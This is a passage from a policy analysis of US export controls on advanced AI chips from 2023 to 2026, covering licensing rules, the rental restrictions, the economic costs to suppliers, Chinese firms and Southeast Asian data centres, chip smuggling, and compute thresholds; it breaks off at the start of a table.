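From October 2024, a data centre in an eligible country could ask BIS to approve it in advance. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* explains that once an operator meets strict security requirements, American exporters can ship to it without a separate licence for each order. BIS justified the programme partly by its civilian benefits in health care, education and food supply. Patients and pupils would gain only indirectly, through a large operator able to pass the review. A university that wanted two servers would still have had to apply for a licence if exports to its country required one.

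On 15 January 2025 the Biden administration published BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licensing to the whole world. It sorted countries into three groups. Companies from the United States and 18 allies could obtain chips with few limits. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China, remained almost entirely cut off. Buyers everywhere else needed licences, within a national ceiling of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s per country. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of some AI models.

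Two exceptions were meant to let ordinary business proceed without a license. The first, for low processing performance, let a recipient take up to 26.9 million TPP a year, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*. At 15,832 TPP per H100, that is about 1,700 chips, more than almost any hospital or university would buy. The second let companies with no Chinese parent receive chips to develop, produce or store products. It did not cover training AI models, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025).

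BIS predicted that the rule would not affect the vast majority of AI technology. The chipmakers' trade association disagreed, telling BIS that the rule imposed worldwide licensing on mainstream consumer and data-centre products, whatever their use (SIA 2025). Its members had sales at stake, and the low-volume exception would have covered most small buyers. But sellers would still have had to check who qualified and count the chips, and a regional cloud company serving thousands of civilian customers could quickly have needed more than the 1,700 chips allowed.

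The predictions were never tested, because BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before most exporters had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. It called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler one, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. BIS sent a final replacement rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

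The Diffusion Rule meanwhile stayed in the regulations. The law firm Pillsbury describes companies deciding for themselves how much risk to take in complying. Exporters asked whether BIS had also stopped enforcing the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies' operations abroad, which the Diffusion Rule had absorbed. BIS replied on 31 May, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that it had not. It added that genuine data-centre operators already using such chips did not have to stop.

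BIS continued to approve particular buyers after the Diffusion Rule ended. In July 2026 it moved the United Arab Emirates into a more trusted group of countries and named the parties there that could receive certain advanced chips without a licence, as Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) reports. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) gives the official reasons, which include the country's status as a major defence partner and a joint plan for a huge AI data centre in Abu Dhabi. The approval depends on who the buyer is and on relations between the two governments, and an Emirati hospital that is not on the list does not benefit directly.

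### The H20 and the January 2026 rule

After the 2023 revision, Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20. Its TPP of about 2,368 and density of about 2.9 put it just outside both tiers. Running an AI model, as opposed to training it, often depends less on arithmetic than on how quickly the chip can fetch data, so the H20's fast memory made it a strong product for that work. Critics of MTOPS, the computer measure of the 1990s, had complained that it also left out the speed of fetching data.

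In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any other chip with comparable memory or communication speed. Such a letter takes effect at once and applies only to the company that receives it. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences, and in August it agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales. Neither the chips nor the military uses that the government had cited changed between April and July.

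The following January, the Trump administration went much further. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. The change covers Nvidia's H200, which has a TPP of 15,832, the same as the H100, and AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900. The H200 has 6.7 times the processing performance of the H20, whose export the government had stopped nine months earlier.

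To get the easier review, an exporter has to certify, among other things, that the sale will not delay any American order or take factory capacity away from one. Shipments of a product to China and Macau also may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped for use in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped 400,000 H200s for use in the United States, it could send at most 200,000 to China and Macau.

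An independent American laboratory must also test samples from every shipment, in the United States, to confirm the chips' stated power. The easier policy applies only to exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan must pass through the United States first. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that Washington at the same time raised tariffs on chips with the same performance limits.

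The remaining conditions concern use. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for a military, intelligence, nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons purpose, and that no such user will have remote access. It must also describe how the buyer screens its customers and list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. These conditions again depend on who the user is, which the 2022 rule avoided because officials thought nobody could determine it reliably. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year as a result.

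Civilian buyers in China now get case-by-case review when they apply for H200s, but a Shanghai hospital group's clinic in Thailand would still face a presumption of denial. If a buyer rents out computing power, neither it nor its customers may share the weights of models trained on the chips with anyone the licence does not name, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, that would stop a Chinese university from publishing a medical model it had trained on rented H200s.

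### The November 2026 rule on renting

Until last month, a Chinese company could lawfully rent computing power on the best American chips. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Data centres in Southeast Asia and elsewhere could therefore serve Chinese customers with chips that were barred from export to China.

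BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) said in a press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written.

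The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows the centre will provide a significant volume of computing to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, such as Russia, Iran, Iraq or Lebanon. BIS reviews applications case by case. An operator that starts serving such customers later also needs a licence, and one already serving them has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one.

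"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 758 H100s.

The limit of 12,000,000 TPP equals about 333 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, at about 36,000 TPP each, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If a training run achieves a third of that peak, a common rough assumption, chips at the limit could repeat the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in about two weeks. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which some AI laws take effect, would take more than twelve years. The limit is therefore high enough for most university research and for most companies that adapt existing models, but too low for a Chinese company that serves a popular chatbot to millions of people, which is also a civilian use.

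How to count computing toward the limit is less clear. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the total includes "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work as a unified whole. It describes the limit as covering computing for Chinese "companies", whereas Wiley describes computing provided to "an entity". The difference matters to small users, because ten Chinese hospitals renting 80 H100s each would together reach 12.7 million TPP, although each alone would be far below the limit. An operator unsure which reading applies may find it simpler to turn some of them away.

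The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion from these countries to China unacceptable. It excludes companies with an American headquarters or parent, provided the exporter files reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia while its Malaysian competitor waits for a licence. Malaysian hospitals and businesses can still rent from the American company, so much of the loss should fall on local operators. Even when excluded, American companies must still follow the rule on Chinese customers.

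Chip designers in these countries face another obstacle. Factories that make advanced chips must presume that an unapproved designer's chip is a restricted data-centre chip until someone shows otherwise, and the November rule removes some of the ways to do so. A Singaporean firm designing car processors could have more trouble getting them made, even if those chips could never run a large AI model.

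The rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, but kept the manufacturing exception. It also appears to have removed the low-volume exception, which would be more useful to a small buyer in Thailand or Brazil now than when BIS wrote it.

### What the civilian provisions cover

| Provision | Civilian users it helps | Civilian users it misses |
|---|---|---|
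| Consumer-chip exclusion, 2023 | Buyers of gaming cards below 4,800 TPP | Buyers of the fastest cards |
| Notification exception, 2023 | Buyers of faster gaming cards and lighter-tier chips | Anyone whose shipment BIS objects to |
| Approved data centres, 2024 | Customers of large, secure operators | Small operators and single institutions |
| Manufacturing exception, 2025 | Companies that develop or make products | Anyone training AI models; firms with Chinese parents |
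| Low-volume exception, 2025, never enforced | Buyers of up to about 1,700 H100s a year | Larger regional cloud companies |
| Case-by-case review for China, January 2026 | Buyers in China of chips up to H200 class | Chinese firms' branches abroad; buyers of newer chips |
| Named Emirati parties, July 2026 | Listed companies and their customers | Everyone else in the country |
| Rental threshold, November 2026 | Chinese firms renting less than about 760 H100s' worth | Larger users, and perhaps small ones counted together |
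| Recommender exemption, November 2026 | Online shops and social media companies | Medicine, science, education, weather forecasting |
| Exclusion for American companies, November 2026 | American-owned firms in the five countries | Local firms, universities and hospitals |

Most of these provisions sort chips by power or buyers by nationality, because an exporter can check both. Only the exemption for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user, names a civilian application. BIS reasons that recommenders "do not pose the same national security threat" as other uses of the same chips. That reasoning would apply at least as well to software that checks mammograms, but the exemption does not cover such software.

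The exemption is also hard to enforce. A cluster that ranks videos can train a language model the same evening, and the data centre's owner may not be able to see the change. The exemption most obviously benefits large companies with many engineers and a commercial interest in training advanced models, the customers BIS most wants to limit. A narrow exemption for medical or scientific computing would have the same weakness but involve far fewer chips.

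BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the text. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on the 12,000,000 figure and on how operators must add up linked sites. It also calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, so a data centre that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions may have to defend rentals it made before the rule existed.

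## Who has paid for the AI chip controls

The AI chip rules have reduced American companies' sales and Chinese companies' computing power. Since November 2026 they have also reduced business for data centres in Southeast Asia. Economists have studied the Entity List, which covers only named organisations, more closely than the chip thresholds. The evidence on the thresholds comes mainly from company accounts, Chinese purchasing records and estimates that analysts made in the weeks after the November rule.

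### American suppliers

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) examines what happened to American companies when BIS put their Chinese customers on the Entity List or one of two smaller lists. The researchers, from the Federal Reserve and the University of Massachusetts, collected the names of 732 listed Chinese companies, universities and institutes and used a database of supply relationships to find their American suppliers. They compared these suppliers, from three years before a listing to three years after it, with firms of similar size in the same industries that also exported to China but had no listed customer.

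In the 20 days after an announcement, the suppliers' share prices fell by 2.5 percent more than general market movements would explain. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and all 156 together lost about $130 billion. A fall in market value reflects losses that investors expect over many years, so it is not comparable with Finan's estimate of $9.3 billion for 1985 alone.

The suppliers' revenue also fell by 8.6 percent and their workforce by 6.6 percent relative to the comparison firms, though their investment did not fall significantly. Banks made them fewer term loans and charged them higher interest. In the three years after a listing, the suppliers did not find replacement customers in the United States or in allied countries.

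Affected suppliers also dropped customers that no rule required them to drop. They ended relationships with unlisted Chinese customers 50 to 75 percent more often than the comparison firms and formed 60 to 68 percent fewer new relationships in China. They probably feared that an unlisted buyer would pass the goods on, or that BIS would list it next. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* calls this a chilling effect and suggests that buyers in other countries may avoid American suppliers for the same reason, as European satellite makers did after 1999. Licensing statistics do not include the spillover cost to an unlisted Chinese carmaker that loses its American supplier in this way.

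The study has two main weaknesses as a guide to the chip rules. The accounts it uses end in 2022, so they show the effect of blacklisting particular customers and almost nothing about the thresholds. Its main comparisons also leave out 17 of the 156 suppliers, because the first blacklisting of a customer was not the one that hurt those firms' share price most. Leaving them out may have raised the estimates somewhat, although the study reports similar, less precise results with all the suppliers included.

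Other studies found less harm. Fukao, Hayakawa and colleagues compared American exports of controlled products to China with exports to other countries from 2017 to 2021 and found no evidence of the effect they expected. Both results can be right, because losing a few listed customers can hurt particular suppliers without changing the trade totals much. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined research spending, patents and earnings calls at 30 leading chip companies in the United States and allied countries since 2017 and found no substantial evidence that the controls had harmed innovation. That fits the New York Fed finding that suppliers cut jobs but kept investing.

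Some of the loss reached ordinary savers through mutual funds. Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli found in *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk* that funds holding the suppliers' shares had lower and more volatile returns.

### Nvidia's bill

The cost of a single decision is clearest for Nvidia's H20 chip. After the licence requirement of April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20s and for supplies it had promised to buy (Nvidia, 2025). It had already sold $4.6 billion of the chips that quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion. Adding the charge to the missed sales would count some chips twice, because the charge presumably covers many of the chips Nvidia could not ship.

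Later licences brought Nvidia little revenue. Those granted in August 2025 earned about $60 million. In February 2026 the government licensed small amounts of the more powerful H200, but these licences had earned nothing when Nvidia next reported on them to investors. Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China in its outlook for the quarter that ended in October 2026. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of a company filing, shows the same assumption for the following quarter.

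Nvidia still grew very quickly. Its revenue for the three months to 25 October 2026 was $115.8 billion, double the figure of a year earlier and 2.6 times that of the quarter in which it lost H20 sales in China. In 2025 it had warned that it could miss out on a $50 billion market in China, according to Computer Weekly. Even if that was a yearly figure, it is only about 11 percent of a year's revenue at the latest quarterly rate.

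Unlike the suppliers in the New York Fed study, Nvidia found other customers, because its chips were in high demand during the AI boom. The H20 was an exception, because few buyers outside China wanted a weakened chip.

### Chinese companies

Listed Chinese firms lost a much larger share of their business than their American suppliers did. In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) used financial records from 2012 to 2024 to compare companies on the Entity List with similar unlisted companies. All three work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. They estimate that listing cut a firm's revenue by 58 percent, its assets by 36 percent and its workforce by 33 percent. Listing had no significant effect on solvency, so the listed firms mostly shrank but survived.

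These losses are only partly spillover costs, because BIS lists many firms for supplying the Chinese armed forces and means to hurt them. The estimates may also be too high, because a listed company can move its business to a new, unlisted one, and Albertson and colleagues say they cannot systematically detect this in their data. Crosignani and colleagues found that listed firms replaced lost American suppliers with Chinese ones and ended up with about as many suppliers as before. If both studies are right, the new suppliers kept the listed firms running, but at a smaller size.

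The chip thresholds affect far more companies than the Entity List, but the evidence on their effects is mostly anecdotal. In November 2023 Alibaba gave up a plan to spin off its cloud business and blamed the American controls. Fortune (2024) reported the following June that Chinese AI companies were rationing their services because they were short of chips. H3C, one of China's largest server makers, later warned that it was running out of H20s, Nover wrote in GZERO Media. The H20 was then the most powerful chip Chinese companies could legally buy.

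Many Chinese companies made up some of the shortage by renting. According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, computing power rented abroad makes up about 23 percent of China's total in 2026. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, cites that figure and says that about two-thirds of the overseas demand goes to Southeast Asia. Multiplying the two gives

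0.23 × 2/3 ≈ 0.15,

so about 15 percent of China's computing power sits in the region that the November rule singles out. Not all of it is at risk, because Chinese firms that rent less than the rule's threshold need no new permission.

China's own AI supercomputers are harder to count. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the number of Chinese systems added to its database fell in 2021 and 2022 and rose again in 2024. The fall began before the October 2022 chip rules, and Chinese owners had already become more secretive because announcing their systems had often led to American sanctions.

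### Universities and hospitals

Chinese universities had been using the restricted chips for ordinary research. In September 2022, just after Washington stopped sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100, a Reuters review found that leading universities and state institutes relied on the A100 (Cyprus Mail, 2022). Some researchers have since looked for substitutes. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025) tested whether discarded cryptocurrency-mining processors could run AI models, partly to ease the shortage in mainland China.

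The shortage does not show up in the publication record. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) found that China's share of the most-cited AI papers in 2025 was well above its share of all AI papers. Chinese papers have also averaged more citations than American ones since about 2019, three years before the chip rules. The controls may still have done harm, because Chinese researchers might have published even more with better chips. Citation counts also depend on how many researchers a country has and whom they cite. And most AI papers do not need the thousands of chips used to train a leading model, so researchers who wanted to work at that scale could have lost a great deal with little effect on the totals.

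C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. Its report, *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for about $1.7 million, or roughly $30,000 each. The purchases were often hidden in large orders from regional resellers.

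Several of the stated purposes were civilian. Peking University's health science centre bought restricted networking equipment for a hospital's medical AI platform. Shanghai Maritime University wanted two data-centre chips and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely, but had not yet awarded the contract. C4ADS notes that the same university had supplied a design institute owned by a state defence company. In these cases the control did not prevent the civilian use, but the buyers had to use unofficial channels, with no assurance of repairs or future supply. Nobody can count the uses lost at hospitals that gave up, because those hospitals signed no contracts.

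### Southeast Asia since November 2026

Southeast Asia had become one of the main beneficiaries of the controls on China. The day before the new rule took effect, Wen (2026) reported in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* that both American and Chinese technology companies had promised to invest billions of dollars in the region. In Malaysia, data centres and cloud computing made up 35 percent of the investment the government approved in the first nine months of 2026.

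On 26 November, a week after the rule took effect, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), Dell and Supermicro told customers that Nvidia would not let their orders ship. It was not publicly known whether the halt was temporary. The halt went further than the rule required, much as suppliers in the New York Fed study had dropped customers that BIS had never listed.

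On 24 November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out Nvidia chips, and six related companies in the region. Malaysia's government told data centres not to deal with them. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reported that Malaysia had attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, so it has a strong interest in staying on good terms with Washington.

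Estimates of the damage to the region vary widely, and each comes from a single source. The economist Garcia Herrero counted data centres with known Chinese owners or tenants, then calculated an upper bound by assuming every unidentified tenant was Chinese. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, quoted a former manager of a Malaysian project. Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026) reported a note from the Malaysian research house Kenanga Research.

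| Estimate | Whose figure | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| 32 percent of working capacity in the four countries is linked to China, and 63 percent at most | Garcia Herrero | No public data on tenants |
| More than 45 percent of capacity in Malaysia and in Thailand is linked to China | Garcia Herrero | Same method |
| Up to half of the region's signed future capacity "may not happen" | Unnamed manager, in Mustaffa | One person's opinion |
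| About 10 percent of Malaysia's planned capacity could be affected | Kenanga Research, in Xinhua | Concerns a different American policy |

The Kenanga figure concerns President Trump's plan, announced in November and still without details, to restrict American companies from building data centres abroad. Some project cancellations in 2027 will therefore result from that plan rather than the chip rule. Other cancelled projects might never have gone ahead anyway. The manager told Mustaffa that operators sometimes reserve far more electricity than they need to lock in the price, so some of the signed capacity may have been speculative.

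Companies outside Asia will share the losses. Garcia Herrero counts $48 billion of syndicated loans for the region's data centres since 2023, of which Southeast Asian banks provided 31 percent, or about $15 billion. American private equity firms own four of the ten largest operators there and are considering selling them. A property consultant in Johor, the centre of Malaysia's boom, told Mustaffa that investment had become "more selective" but had not left. Data centres that serve social media and online shops may be largely unaffected. If Chinese tenants leave, local firms may be able to rent the empty space more cheaply, but it will be of little use for AI if Nvidia's servers do not arrive.

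### Whether the controls speed up Chinese chips

Critics argue that the largest cost will come later. Chinese companies that cannot buy American chips buy Chinese ones, and those orders fund the development of better ones. Programmers then adapt their software to the new chips, which makes it harder for Nvidia to win the customers back. Eventually Chinese chipmakers compete abroad too, and American companies have less revenue to spend on research. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, warned that the AI Diffusion Rule would isolate American firms from the world market and create openings for Chinese rivals.

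There is good evidence that firms on the Entity List replaced their American suppliers. Other research on China, reviewed by Albertson and colleagues, found that a 2007 American rule on exports for military use raised research spending by about 50 percent at the firms it affected. Several studies they cite also found that listed firms filed more patents, but research using a European patent database found that listed firms produced fewer and weaker ones. Higher research spending also does not guarantee a competitive product, especially when a firm is reinventing something it used to buy.

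DeepSeek, the leading Chinese AI company, has moved part of its work to Chinese chips. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models relied on Nvidia's H800, and presents efficient models as one response to the restrictions. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reported this month that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model. Nvidia has lost business as a result. But answering users' questions is easier to move to weaker chips than training, because a company can spread separate questions over many machines that hardly need to communicate.

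The Chinese chips remain much weaker. Garcia Herrero puts the performance of Huawei's Ascend 950DT and a rival from Cambricon at 55 to 75 percent below that of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Matching one H100 would therefore take about 2.2 to four of these chips, and the buyer would also have to pay for the extra electricity and connections. SMIC, the main Chinese manufacturer of advanced chips, has limited capacity, which AI companies share with makers of phones and cars.

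The gap in completed data centres is wide as well. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch found that China has plenty of energy, but that Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and that its best chips use electricity less efficiently. The comparison covers one site in each country, so it does not measure the national gap. Still, a flagship Huawei site would not be so far behind if the controls had already brought Chinese substitutes level with American chips.

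Supporters of the controls also doubt that China needed them as a reason to replace foreign suppliers. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* cites a Chinese government roadmap from September 2015, years before the chip rules, that planned to replace most imports in key industries by 2025. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets that argument against the view that Washington acted too early and should have kept China dependent on foreign suppliers.

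The 2015 plan weakens the critics' case but does not refute it. A government can pay for factories, but Chinese internet companies had little commercial reason to buy Huawei's AI chips while they could get Nvidia's. The controls gave Huawei customers in addition to its subsidies. Nobody knows how many years this saved China in catching up, because the subsidies and the controls grew over the same period.

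The critics' own forecasts suggest that most of the lost sales would at first go to firms outside China. *Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025), an ITIF paper, models a complete end to American chip sales to China. American firms would lose about $77 billion in the first year, of which South Korean firms would gain $21 billion, European Union firms $15 billion, Taiwanese firms $14 billion and Japanese firms $12 billion. Mainland Chinese firms would gain $9 billion, or 12 percent of the lost sales. The modelled policy is much stricter than the current one and covers all semiconductors. The first-year figure is also a poor guide to the long run, when Chinese factories would have had time to expand. But the model implies that much of the result would depend on allied governments, as it did under CoCom. Targeted Chinese firms bought more machines from ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing equipment,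 for several years until the Netherlands restricted the sales too.

### Why defenders want a broad rule

Defenders of the controls accept that civilians lose something but argue that a narrower rule would not work, because Chinese policy encourages civilian institutions to share technology with the armed forces. They say that if Washington exempted medicine and universities, military hospitals and military laboratories inside universities would buy the chips.

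There is evidence for this worry. In July 2025 the Harbin Institute of Technology, which works on missiles and satellites, bought a server with eight A100s, according to a Reuters investigation summarised by 3DTested. Beihang University, which does aerospace and defence research, bought a workstation with four of them in March 2026. In 2025 a medical university run by the Chinese air force sought eight H200s for a system to support medical AI and biosurveillance. An official applying a medical exemption would have had to decide whether the system was for patients, for detecting biological weapons or for both. C4ADS accuses universities of using their academic status to justify imports and obscure their military and intelligence ties.

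An exemption for small purchases would be easier to apply, since an exporter can count chips. Eight A100s are far too few to train a leading AI model, but they are enough for useful work on missile guidance or satellite images. The exemption would therefore have helped Harbin as much as any hospital. It would do little harm if Washington mainly fears very large models, but if Washington fears many modest military programmes, the exemption would let most of them through.

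The defenders' other main argument is that chips are scarce. Suppose factories can make one million chips a year and customers want 1.3 million, including 200,000 for Chinese customers. If Nvidia shared the chips out in proportion, Chinese customers would get about 154,000. A ban would send those chips to other buyers. A research team in Shanghai would lose computing power, but one in Toronto or Chennai might gain it, so civilian users worldwide need not be worse off overall. The January 2026 condition that sales to China must not delay American orders rests on the same reasoning.

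Nvidia's doubled revenue supports the argument that other buyers wanted its chips, but they did not want the H20 in large numbers. The argument also assumes that supply is fixed, which is reasonable for a few months but less so over several years. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer, so chipmakers are expanding to meet the orders they expect. Steady Chinese demand would probably have led them to build more.

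The buyers who gain from the controls are also unlikely to resemble those who lose. The largest cloud companies bought 56 percent of the data-centre products that Nvidia sold in its latest quarter, or $60.1 billion of $107.6 billion. A chip denied to a Chinese hospital is therefore more likely to go to an American technology company than to a hospital elsewhere, although the company may rent it to a hospital.

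Some economists argue that the controls could benefit the United States overall. Crosignani and colleagues cite a model in which broad limits on semiconductors raise American welfare by slowing the transfer of technology to a competitor. Their own measurements don't include any such gain or the value of any delay to Chinese weapons, so the controls could have been worthwhile even if American suppliers lost a lot of money.

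### Smuggled chips

Large numbers of restricted chips appear to have reached China anyway. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up there despite the controls. They work at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry. An H100, with its share of the server, network and cooling, needs very roughly 1.5 kilowatts, so the estimate is equivalent to about a million H100s:

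1,500,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.5 = 1,000,000.

Newer chips use more power each, so the true number would be smaller and the chips individually faster.

Nanos and colleagues rely partly on a mismatch in trade statistics. China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan records as exports to China. Some mismatch is normal, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sent them. A Taiwanese server shipped through Malaysia counts as Taiwanese when it reaches China. Many of these are ordinary servers that need no licence. But the servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average price of $350,000 to $450,000, which suggests that many held AI chips. Nanos and colleagues put this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. The estimates come from one firm, which used incomplete data and does not publish its private sources.

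Other evidence confirms that smuggling happens but does not show how much. In an earlier investigation with The New York Times, C4ADS searched more than 100,000 purchasing documents for banned chips and found buyers that were on the Entity List for supporting the Chinese military. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that he now believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips (PBS News, 2026, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*).

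Smuggling weakens the security argument for the controls. The Harbin institute got its chips, while a Chinese hospital that obeyed the law may have gone without. Smugglers also charge for their risk, and a well-funded military laboratory can usually pay more than a provincial university. When that happens, the controls do the most harm to the civilian users they were least meant to stop.

Defenders of the controls conclude instead that Washington should close the remaining routes. They can point out that a smuggler who delivers eight chips in a box cannot easily supply a data centre with 100,000, along with technicians and spare parts. But if SemiAnalysis is right about the total, smugglers have been moving chips on an industrial scale. Exempting civilian buyers would make smuggling easier, since smugglers would need only a false invoice.

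Smuggling also reduces the civilian costs of the controls, because it gives Chinese users more chips than they could have bought legally. Nvidia was paid for the smuggled chips when it first sold them, so some of its "lost" Chinese market appears in its accounts as sales to other countries. If $11 billion of smuggled servers reached China in 2026, they were worth about a fifth of the $50 billion market that Nvidia said it could miss, though the price of a server includes parts that Nvidia does not make. Stricter enforcement would cost Nvidia those sales unless other customers bought the chips.

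### China's own controls

China has also restricted exports, and its controls affect civilian users in other countries. In 2023 it limited exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, LEDs and fibre-optic cable. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes these limits as retaliation for the American chip rules. Manufacturers in Europe and Japan that had no part in the American decision also needed the metals.

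China's earlier limits on rare earths suggest that such losses may shrink with time. In 2010 it restricted exports of these metals during a dispute with Japan over islands. According to research reviewed by Albertson and colleagues, industries outside China that depended on rare earths then innovated more and increased their exports. Critics of the American rules fear a similar effect, in which customers cut off by a supplier learn to manage without it. However, China still dominates the supply of rare earths, and Garcia Herrero considers this a major source of leverage in its talks with Washington. The trade truce between the two governments ends on 10 January 2027.

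China's newest proposal, a draft its commerce ministry published on 16 October 2026, would control exports of 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne (2026), in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, reported that the draft would cover running restricted models on servers abroad but not using them through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases and would make licensing simpler for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

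The draft came a month before the American rule on renting, so it was not a reply to that rule, and the ministry's stated aims do not include retaliation. It would mainly burden foreign companies that want a private copy of a restricted Chinese model, such as a bank or hospital that may not send its records to an outside server, and the Chinese firms that would sell to them. A hospital that uses a model already released to the public would lose nothing. Exporters already bear some of the burden, because they must register transfers of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026).

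## Compute thresholds in law and in proposed treaties

The chip rules control who may buy or rent AI hardware, while compute thresholds apply to what developers do with it. The thresholds are based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. A small cluster running for a year can reach the same total as a large one running for a month. The export rules instead use total processing performance (TPP), which measures speed.

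A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties or a ban apply. Under a reporting threshold, a developer must tell a government or the public about a large model, and usually about how it manages the risks. Under a licensing threshold, the developer needs permission before it trains the model or sends it abroad, and under a ban it may not train the model. Current American and European laws rely mainly on reporting, while researchers and campaigners have proposed licences and bans.

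Most of these thresholds address catastrophic risk in general, such as terrorists using a model to make a biological weapon or people losing control of an AI system. A company that trains a very large civilian model is therefore an intended target of the law. Its compliance costs are spillovers in the strict sense only where the law's aim is military, which was true mainly of the American control on exporting models.

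### How large the limits are

Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. In a real training run, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a common assumption is that they reach about 35 percent of their top speed. Three months is about 7.86 million seconds, so each chip performs

10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7,860,000 ≈ 2.75 × 10²¹ operations.

If an H100 performs 2.75 × 10²¹ operations in three months, a developer needs about 36,000 of them to reach 10²⁶ operations in that time, and about 360 to reach 10²⁴. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the 2025 price of sixteen H100s as about $500,000. At that price, 36,000 cost about $1.1 billion and 360 cost about $11 million. Few organisations can spend a billion dollars on chips, but many drug companies and some universities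 could afford $11 million.

| Rule or proposal | Threshold, in operations | H100s needed for three months | What applies above it |
|---|---|---|---|
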